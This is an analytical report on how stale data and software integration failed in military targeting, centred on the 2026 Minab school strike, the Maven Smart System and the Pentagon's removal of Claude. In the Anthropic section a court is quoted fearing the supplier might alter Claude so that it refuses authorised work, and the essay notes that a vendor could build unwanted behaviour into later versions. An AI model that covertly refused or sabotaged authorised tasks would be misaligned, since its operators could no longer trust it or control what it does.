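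The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how an outdated database entry can cause a safeguard to fail. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency and had used a poor method to find its address. Database checks should have revealed that the building was an embassy, but the embassy had moved in 1996 and none of the databases that reviewers used to validate targets had its new location. Press accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, also mention outdated data.

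One remedy is to check records more often. If each check takes half an hour, reviewing 100,000 records every year would take 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 28 analysts. The average record would then be six months old, and about 0.5 per cent would be wrong at the assumed rate of change. It would take less work to require a fresh image only when staff propose a target whose record is more than a year old. That would focus effort where mistakes could kill people, but it would cause delay when the target is urgent. An overlay could help by comparing new satellite pictures with old entries and flagging differences, but someone with authority over the official record would still have to correct it. Otherwise, the next system to read MIDB would get the old entry again.

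### Facts that no system holds

Some of the missing facts are about the planner's own forces. In the cruise-missile example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, only the squadron knows whether the two available pilots are qualified to fire the weapon.

A better model would not solve this problem, because the software's data does not show which pilots are qualified. The model could only estimate the odds. If three-quarters of the squadron's pilots were qualified and the software picked two at random, both would be qualified only about 56 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75). Nearly half of such plans would fail, and they would look the same on the screen as the others.

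A database should distinguish "qualified", "not qualified" and "unknown", but a simple program may treat a missing restriction as permission. If the designers instead treat every unknown as a refusal, the software will leave usable aircraft on the ground. Showing the planner that the information is missing is safer than either approach, though planners will again have to make some of the telephone calls that the software was supposed to eliminate.

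Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list other last-minute questions from their own experience. A ship reports that half of its vertical launch cells have failed, and planners need to know which types of Tomahawk missile remain in the working cells, not just the total number of missiles aboard. Other planners want to know whether a base has external fuel tanks to extend an aircraft's range, or whether a crew may use a substitute weapon. Units often keep details like these in spreadsheets, notebooks or their members' memories.

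One recommendation is to digitise the reports, convert them to standard formats and turn them into live feeds that the machine-learning aid can cross-check. Most of the work would fall to squadrons and depots, whose staff would have to keep the entries current, while a distant headquarters would benefit. A complete, current account of which crews can fly and which missiles work would also be very valuable to an enemy spy, so the force would have to spend more on protecting it.

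### Fields that change meaning

Two systems can exchange a number without error even though they define it differently. One database may record height above sea level and another height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, and the two can differ by tens of metres. A date may refer to when a camera took a picture or when an analyst filed it. The receiving computer accepts the value in either case because it is a valid number or date.

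In Afghanistan in December 2001, an American air controller used a handheld satellite navigation receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position. The Washington Post reported the following year that he had to produce them again in another format for a B-52 crew. The receiver's battery died before he passed them on. After he replaced it, the screen showed coordinates in the right format, but they were the receiver's own position. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies. The software had worked as intended, since the receiver was designed to show its own position when it restarted.

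Write-back adds a subtler version of this fault. For example, an overlay might class a bridge as "damaged", "closed" or "destroyed", while the old system has only "usable" and "not usable". Engineers map all three labels to "not usable", so when the overlay next reads the old system, it has to convert "not usable" back into one of its own labels. If the engineers chose "destroyed" as the default, the overlay will list a bridge that was closed for a day as destroyed, and neither system will contain any sign of a mistake.

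Engineers can catch many of these errors by sending test records to the other system and back and checking that they return unchanged. They also need a dictionary that gives the unit, reference point and definition of every field. Someone who understands the old data has to write it, and that person may have retired. A shared data model reduces the number of translations needed. Connecting 15 systems directly to one another could require 105 translations (15 × 14 ÷ 2), whereas connecting each to a shared model requires 15. However, a wrong definition in the shared model affects every system that relies on it.

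### Two tracks for one object

When two radars each report an aircraft, software must decide whether the reports refer to the same one. It usually compares the positions and allows for each sensor's error. If one radar typically errs by 200 metres and the other by 300, their combined error is about 360 metres, the square root of 200² + 300². A designer might merge any two reports within three times that distance, or roughly 1,080 metres. A much smaller limit will often make one aircraft appear as two, while a larger one will merge two aircraft flying close together, so the display shows only one of them.

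Old equipment makes it harder to tell whether two reports describe the same vehicle. Its messages may omit the sensor's margin of error, so engineers have to assume one. Clocks may also disagree. A vehicle moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in a minute, so two accurate reports made a minute apart may look like two vehicles unless the software has the time of each observation. Duplicate tracks can make an enemy company look like a battalion and lead a commander to waste ammunition on empty positions.

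The opposite problem is one label that refers to two objects. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Fisher and Kingma examined the ship's data in *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (2001). The ship first gave the airliner one track number, then switched to the number another US ship had assigned it. The original number went to a descending military aircraft elsewhere. The captain asked about the original number, which may be one reason the crew believed the climbing airliner was diving towards them. Stress and expectation also played a large part in the decision.

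To prevent such confusion, a network can wait before reusing retired numbers, record every label change and let one station make the final decision on identity. Sharing raw radar echoes would also help, where the links can carry them. Operators can examine the remaining conflicts, but they have the least time for this in a busy battle, when conflicts are most common.

### Lost scores, lost times and delay

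When an old format has no field for a confidence score, engineers can set a threshold, such as 0.9, and send the old system only objects that score at least that high. If the scores are accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 objects that score exactly 0.9 are misidentified. On the operator's screen, those 100 look just as certain as an object that three people identified by eye.

A missing sighting time can do more harm than a missing score. Suppose a drone photographs a launcher at 14:00, an analyst approves the label at 14:06, the overlay sends the message at 14:10 and a gun is ready at 14:15. If the old format records only the time of sending, the artillery officer thinks the sighting is five minutes old when it is 15. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 7.5 kilometres away by then, instead of the 2.5 the officer would expect.

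Data in a central database sometimes never reaches everyone on the network who needs it. The US military's investigation of the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital found that the aircraft had taken off early, without its no-strike list. The hospital was on the list at headquarters. The aircraft's electronic systems then failed in flight, so the crew could not send video or exchange electronic messages. Investigators also found serious human errors, including that the crew mistook the hospital for another building.

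Adding a field to a message standard would solve the problem of lost scores and times, but every system that reads the message would need an update, including those of allies. It is easier to put a link or reference number in the remarks line so that an operator can look up the original record, but this fails when the operator's network is down or has a lower classification than the record. Commanders can also set an expiry time after which a sighting needs fresh confirmation. Short limits will discard some good targets, particularly buildings and parked vehicles, so the limit should depend on how easily the object can move.

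### Sensor data unlike the training data

Probasco and colleagues illustrate this problem with software that finds flooded buildings in aerial images. A model trained on pictures of Houston may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape and buildings look different. Changes in behaviour can have the same effect. Models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. An enemy can similarly disrupt a military model by changing tactics, and has a reason to do so deliberately.

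The old system may create a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives. For example, engineers might train a classifier on original images, then connect it to a legacy feed that compresses every picture to save bandwidth. The compressed pictures show familiar scenes but lack the fine edges that the model relied on. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, because the detail is lost in the link between the camera and the model.

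When targets are rare, even a small loss of accuracy can overwhelm a staff with false alerts. If 20 of 10,000 objects are missile launchers, a model that finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else will produce 19 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5 per cent in a new region, the same 19 correct alerts will come with about 500 false ones. Analysts would probably notice that increase, but they could easily overlook a rise in missed launchers.

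Probasco and her co-authors recommend testing under varied operating conditions and telling users where a system performs poorly. The images needed to test a system for a future war may not exist. Engineers can collect images of similar terrain or simulate bad weather, but both require guesses about the enemy. Once fighting starts, analysts can label a sample of new images each day and compare their labels with the model's results. This takes skilled people away from urgent work, and a headquarters that cut its staff based on the model's peacetime performance may have nobody to do it.

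### Updates that break another component

An incomplete update contributed to the failure of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact value in binary arithmetic. Its computer cut the number off after 24 bits, which lost about a ten-millionth of a second per count. After 100 hours of continuous operation, the error had grown to about a third of a second. An Iraqi Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers.

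Both times in the calculation had originally contained nearly the same error, so subtracting one from the other cancelled most of it. Robert Skeel, a mathematician, explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine, but not everywhere it was needed. The program then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the error no longer cancelled. GAO found that corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

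A language model can cause a similar problem even when its ability has not declined. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave two versions of GPT-4 the same programming exercises. The share of answers that ran directly fell from 52 per cent for the March version to 10 per cent for the June version. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which a person would ignore but a computer tried to execute. With the marks removed, it did better than the March version. A military program that expects only a grid reference could fail in the same way if a new model adds a polite sentence before it.

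Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models would make retesting a constant job. A headquarters with 50 applications and a new model every month would have 600 combinations of model and application to retest each year. Engineers can automate much of this with a set of past cases whose answers are known. They can also run the new version beside the old one for a while, or keep each application on its current version until it passes with the new one. Each precaution uses computing power or leaves known faults in service for longer. Replacing the old systems would remove some fragile connections, but new systems have their own faults, such as the access-control flaws that Army reviewers found in an early NGC2 prototype.

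### Losing a supplier: the Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon had to remove one of its main AI models from systems in daily use. The cause was a contract dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, rather than a technical failure.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version for national security work, mostly through other companies' platforms. Contractors had built Claude into their own products or used it to create them. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data.

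In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its contract restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI made possible. He also said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

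Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By the court's account, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk. He also suggested he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

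On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of a later appeals ruling. The deadline was therefore 2 September. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of court cases, records Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. Anthropic saw this as a contradiction, since the Pentagon would be unlikely to keep using a supplier it really considered a saboteur. But the delay also had a practical reason, because the country was at war and cutting off a model overnight could have stopped the programs that depended on it.

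Engineers had to find Claude in their systems before they could remove it. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), citing a memo that Breaking Defense obtained, reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems and remove Anthropic's products by 1 September. A prime contractor may know which programs call Claude directly, but not which of its subcontractors' tools do. Sculley and colleagues described such tools as undeclared consumers. Engineers then have to rewrite the instructions they had tuned for Claude, test the new model's answers and get approval to run the new model on classified networks.

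On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. The Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", he said (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) puts the delay at more than a month and says nobody has explained it. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. It puts the delay at about two months, but the dates it gives, late August and early October, are less than two months apart.

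The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic posed a security risk. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into deployed models, could not enforce its terms by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and based its case on a loss of trust. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different vendor.

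On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one in a case about a designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said that it respectfully disagreed and pointed to the California ruling. On 13 October, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

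Because there is no back door, the supplier cannot switch off or alter a model already in use. It could still build unwanted behavior into the next version, which the customer will want within months. Every AI company has that power over its future models, whatever its politics, and a buyer can reduce the risk only by testing each version and keeping an alternative ready.

Officials and vendors describe the change of models as a success. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have an interest in a smooth transition, and neither has published a comparison. The Pentagon could compare the old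 and new models by having both summarize the same intelligence reports and counting the errors and omissions.

One official, speaking anonymously to Vincent, suggested that connections matter more than the choice of model. The official pays for Claude at home and estimated that 20 minutes with it produces as much as four hours on government systems. The official said this was because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, offered no programming interface, no way to build agents and no access to the user's inbox. This is one person's estimate of office work and is weak evidence about targeting.

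Michael called the Pentagon's dependence on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and wants several suppliers. Having several would make it easier to replace a model that fell behind or whose maker left, but it would also require more testing. A headquarters that kept three models ready for each of its 50 applications would have 150 combinations to test, or 1,800 tests a year if all three models changed monthly. Maven would be harder to replace than any model inside it, because engineers would have to rebuild its connections to the old systems, its access rules and the applications that staff have made on it.

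## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside the apparent target, a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building had once been part of that base. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System (MSS), while their official record still described the school as a military facility. The strike is the best-documented case of a fast AI layer running on top of an old database, but the Pentagon has not published its findings, and most of the evidence comes from satellite images and anonymous officials quoted by reporters.

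Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. The highest, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from Iranian state media, cited by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report of July 2026. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). In March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, for the US radio network NPR. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from late November, gives 156 deaths, 120 of them children. Human Rights Watch checked lists of victims against the names on body bags and caskets and quickly matched some of them, but did not produce its own total. AP (2026), which reconstructed the attack in July, put the number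 of children killed at over 100 and found that no final accounting existed.

### How the school stayed in the database

Specialised analysts designate a building as a possible target years in advance, under several layers of oversight. Once in the database, the building may go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. A former senior defence official described this practice to the Guardian, in a story Reader Supported News also carried as *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The practice leaves much of the checking until the weeks before a war, when analysts have the least time for it.

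Reporters have traced the site's history through satellite pictures. The CNN findings in the table come from The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*. The Bloomberg findings come from Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter that summarises Bloomberg's investigation.

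| Date | At the site | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound | CNN |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance | CNN |
| 2017 | The dividing walls and separate entrances appear complete | Bloomberg |
| 2018 | A commercial picture shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Bloomberg |
| 2019 | A US analyst notices the changes and records them | Bloomberg |
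| December 2025 | Dozens of children are playing in the schoolyard | CNN |

The analyst made the 2019 note in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so it never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody changed the entry. These details come from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The US military therefore had the correct information for more than six years, but not where the people choosing targets would see it.

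The error at Minab also matched what the planners expected. They wanted to hit a military site and the entry described one, so nothing in the record prompted anyone to check it again. In the invented warehouse example at the start, by contrast, intelligence staff stopped at an entry reading "civilian storage" because it conflicted with the proposal to strike.

The age of the data is less clear. CNN's sources describe information more than ten years old, while the New York Times, according to The Decoder, reported that the imagery was seven years old. A picture from about 2019 should have shown the walls and probably the playground, since both were visible from above by 2018. If both reports are correct, the record of a naval facility had a picture of a school attached. The reviewers may have failed to recognise the school, or may never have compared the picture with the record.

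### MIDB, MARS and the earlier warnings

The official record of the building was in MIDB, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs. Human Rights Watch, citing the New York Times, states that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data. CENTCOM could question an entry in MIDB, but any correction had to go through DIA.

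MIDB still depends heavily on manual entry, and its problems predate the Minab strike. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. In a 2020 audit, GAO warned of long-standing deficiencies in the database, including its inability to support machine learning.

Its replacement, MARS, was about a year late in 2024, and The Decoder and Harici describe it as years behind schedule by 2026. When Bloomberg asked, DIA did not directly address the delay or the database's flaws, and instead cited the thorough work of its assigned analysts.

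The delay matters, but an earlier changeover might not have saved the school. CNN's sources said that MARS, like MIDB, marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. A modern database keeps any errors in the entries it copies from an older one. To prevent this error, MARS would have needed either a connection to the tool with the 2019 note or an automatic comparison with recent pictures, as well as an analyst with the time and authority to act on the result.

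### Overridden alerts and an optional check

Before the war, analysts had to update thousands of records. Hundreds of new locations had been added to the potential target lists in the preceding weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. CNN's sources said the analysts began with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces. They gave fixed facilities a lower priority and did not reach the one in Minab.

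This order makes sense for finding targets, because a missile launcher may have moved since yesterday while a naval base stays where it is. It makes less sense for protecting civilians, because a building's use can change without any sign of it in the old entry. Analysts could have spent some of their time on the oldest records of fixed sites in towns, although that would have left less time to track launchers.

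According to The New Arab and Harici, the platform for developing targets contained alerts that the intelligence was out of date and needed checking. A senior officer had to approve each target before it could be added to a strike list, and senior commanders approved the lists despite the alerts. Two of CNN's sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

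This weakens the simplest account, that an obsolete database misled everyone who used it. The database was wrong about the building, but it correctly marked its information as old. However, an alert is of limited use when many records carry it. A commander could have learned from it that the Minab entry might be wrong, but someone had to look at a new picture to distinguish a base that now contained a school from one that had not changed since 2013.

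Target vetting, which The Decoder describes as optional in US doctrine, might have led someone to do that. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started formal vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and said he could barely fill posts in it as early as 2017.

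If CENTCOM skipped vetting, the Pentagon could require it for every fixed target with an old record. If staff did vet the target and still approved it, requiring the same check would accomplish little. They would need sources independent of the official entry, as reviewers needed before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

A former Pentagon employee told TribLive that a second safeguard, the no-strike list, was known to be out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after Hegseth cut the responsible office. Even if doctrine makes a check optional, the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch points out. Lawyers may disagree about what was feasible with thousands of records to update, but the United States was partly responsible for the shortage of time because it chose when to begin the attack.

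### Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry

In September 2026 Bloomberg published a detailed account of the internal inquiry, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan's summary, the officials blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. The newsletter's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, but its text lists AI as one of several causes. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, also reports that officials knew within hours that the US military was responsible.

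The staff cuts reversed a recent expansion. According to Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm under an August 2022 plan. Bloomberg reported, according to Erfan, that Hegseth's orders cut such staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 across the department. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Captain Tim Hawkins, CENTCOM's spokesman, denied to TribLive that only one person had the job, but would not give another number.

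Other evidence broadly supports this account. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had not fully carried out any of the 2022 plan's 11 objectives by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. In July, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up to advise on civilian harm, shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Officials said the remaining staff could not investigate the Minab strike.

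More staff might have caught the mistake, but current and former civilian-harm personnel told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team could have helped the military avoid casualties in Iran. A team of ten could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a few days, but it could have picked out older records of targets in populated areas. The emphasis on threats to US forces left this kind of sorting undone.

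Bloomberg reported that MSS cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

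Palantir's statement and the staff's expectation can both be genuine. The people who used the overlay thought it checked the records, while Palantir thought someone else did, so neither took responsibility for checking them. Palantir has a commercial and perhaps a legal interest in saying that the checks were not its job. A written list of the checks that MSS performed, shown to operators beside each target, would have made the misunderstanding less likely.

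### Whether AI caused the strike

In March, within two weeks of the strike, officials told the New York Times that AI was unlikely to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the reasoning behind this view. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said the compound was a deliberate target from a list that CENTCOM had built over decades. The military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, so AI was not needed to find a naval base that analysts had catalogued long before.

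By this account, more AI might have prevented the strike. Human reviewers normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new pictures pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone requested this for Minab. Without an older picture for comparison, a reviewer had little reason to doubt the record. Even an internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

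The argument convincingly explains how the building got onto the list. It does less to explain why the building was still listed on 28 February, and Albergotti's article appeared months before CNN reported the overridden alerts and Bloomberg reported what staff had expected of MSS. The argument also treats human and machine error as alternatives. An officer who relies on software for a check it does not perform has made a human error, but that error would not have occurred without the software.

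Crootof, a law professor writing in Lawfare, blames the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for choosing targets and thinks it would be a mistake to blame the technology, even if AI turned out to have played a part. She argues that bad data probably led to the strike, and that AI makes the results of bad data faster and more numerous. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. The problem is therefore older than MSS, and the Pentagon already had policies for reducing it when Hegseth's cuts began.

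Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, takes a similar position in O'Connor's article. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, also quoted in the article, puts more weight on the design of the AI systems. He says that because software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a flaw in it can have outsized effects.

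The accounts agree that the record was out of date, so its role in the strike is fairly certain. If the entry had described a school, planners would have taken the building off the list, whatever software they used. The Belgrade bombing shows that an outdated address can survive a review even without modern AI. AI may have contributed to the Minab strike by speeding up planning. MSS let CENTCOM prepare more strikes for the first day than its staff could have by older methods. In a slower campaign, CENTCOM might not have struck a low-priority site until someone had checked it.

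The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a top target of the US campaign, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, so planners with slower tools might still have chosen Minab for the first day. Commanders, not MSS, decided the scale of the assault and approved the target list. Officials involved in the inquiry have said anonymously that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, which is plausible, but the evidence so far is much stronger that the stale record and the failure to check it were causes.

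### Conflicting claims about Claude

Claude was part of MSS at the time, and the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic had peaked the day before the strike, so many people asked whether Claude had chosen the school. Published accounts differ even on what Claude did in the campaign.

- The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.
- Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents for MSS. He attributes the suggestion and ranking of targets to MSS itself, and says that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions.
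- Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the subject, told GZERO Media (2026) that MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, and 5,000 with them. She named Claude as one of those models.

Some of the conflict may come from the ambiguity of the word "suggest". A program could be said to suggest a base when it retrieves it from a catalogue, summarises its file and places it in a ranked list, even though an analyst had nominated the site years before. Manson's figures imply that MSS could have handled roughly as many targets as there were on the first day without a language model, if processing a target means the same thing in both of her estimates.

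Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described what MSS did in Iran without distinguishing between the models inside it. The system combined radar, drone, satellite and other data into one picture, found the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed routes of attack and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. At each of these steps, MSS could have treated the Minab entry as correct and produced an otherwise sound plan to strike the wrong building.

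None of these sources shows that Claude handled the file on the school. If it did summarise the file, a reader could have mistaken an accurate summary of the old classification for a new assessment. Anthropic may be unable to determine whether Claude handled the file, since a California court found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. The Pentagon's logs of what Claude received and returned would settle the question.

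### The checks Palantir added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to MSS that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, they look for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Some CENTCOM staff had thought the system already did something close to this. The change shows that Palantir considers such a check technically possible. It does not prove that the company was at fault, since companies often add safeguards after accidents that their products did not cause.

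Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could also compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. At Minab, such a comparison might have shown, long before anyone planned a strike, that one source labeled the site "naval" and another labeled it "school." The method would work less well where maps are incomplete or where an enemy labels a barracks as a clinic, so it is better suited to prompting a review than to deciding a target's status.

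The number of warnings will matter as much as their accuracy. Suppose the new check examines 1,000 targets and flags 100, and an analyst needs half an hour to resolve each warning. Ten analysts could clear them in five hours, a tolerable delay for strikes planned days ahead. If the check flagged 900, the same analysts would need 45 hours, and a commander in a hurry might override the warnings, as senior officers reportedly did with the alerts from MIDB and MARS. A stronger design would keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named person had looked at a recent picture of it and recorded the reason for approving the strike.

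Palantir and the Pentagon have published no test of the new functions. A useful test would run them on the records as they stood on 27 February, including the Minab entry, and count how many other doubtful sites they found. Any corrections would then have to reach the official database. If an analyst only dismissed the target in MSS, the dismissal would stay there, as the 2019 note stayed in its separate tool, and the next planner would still find the naval facility in MIDB.

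### An inquiry without a published report

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from DIA, study all the available intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the mission. Cohen's sources said that the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and pointed to US responsibility. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July.

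A US official told Cohen that the separate inquiry, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace the third stage because someone independent of the agencies involved needed to examine the mistake. One of Cohen's anonymous sources replied that the inquiry and the third stage could have run at the same time. The sources also suspected a political motive. DIA's third-stage assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost his job.

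The general submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. The official told Cohen that the delay since then was due to the need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The history of the record is consistent with that explanation. But according to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, while its commanders were still striking Iran. Staff using the same databases and software therefore could not learn from what the investigators had heard.

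The administration has not publicly accepted the findings that officials describe in private. Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. In July Trump conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive. He also suggested, without evidence, that pictures of missile fragments might be AI-generated.

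Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings that month. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for at least an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the department was doing to prevent a repeat. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. O'Connor wrote on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, that the Pentagon had not yet released its findings.

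## Whether replacing the old systems is safer

The failure at Minab makes replacement look attractive. Much of the argument for rebuilding first is that a new system could drop the old message formats and patched connections that an overlay has to work around. But building the new system, moving the data into it and keeping the old one running in the meantime can each fail too. Two American programmes have gone far enough to show how. The Air Force spent ten years on new software for its air operations centres and then cancelled it. The Army's NGC2 finished its prototype phase in July 2026 and is now going to I Corps, the headquarters that oversees Army troops across the Pacific.

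### The Air Force's cancelled upgrade

The software that air operations centres used in 2017, version 10.1, combined 43 applications that Air Force, Army and joint offices maintained separately. One of them, TBMCS, produces the air tasking order. In 2007 the Air Force chose a successor, version 10.2, which was to join 48 applications into a single system. Each application would offer its functions to the others as shared services, so engineers could update one program or fix a security flaw without disrupting the rest.

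The main public account of what went wrong is the DoD Inspector General's *A Critical Change to the Air Operations Center–Weapon System Increment 10.2 Program* (2017). In 2013 the Air Force expected development to cost $375 million. By September 2016 it expected $745 million, and its estimate of the programme's lifetime cost had risen from $2.7 billion to almost $3.6 billion. The full deployment decision had slipped by three years, to December 2019.

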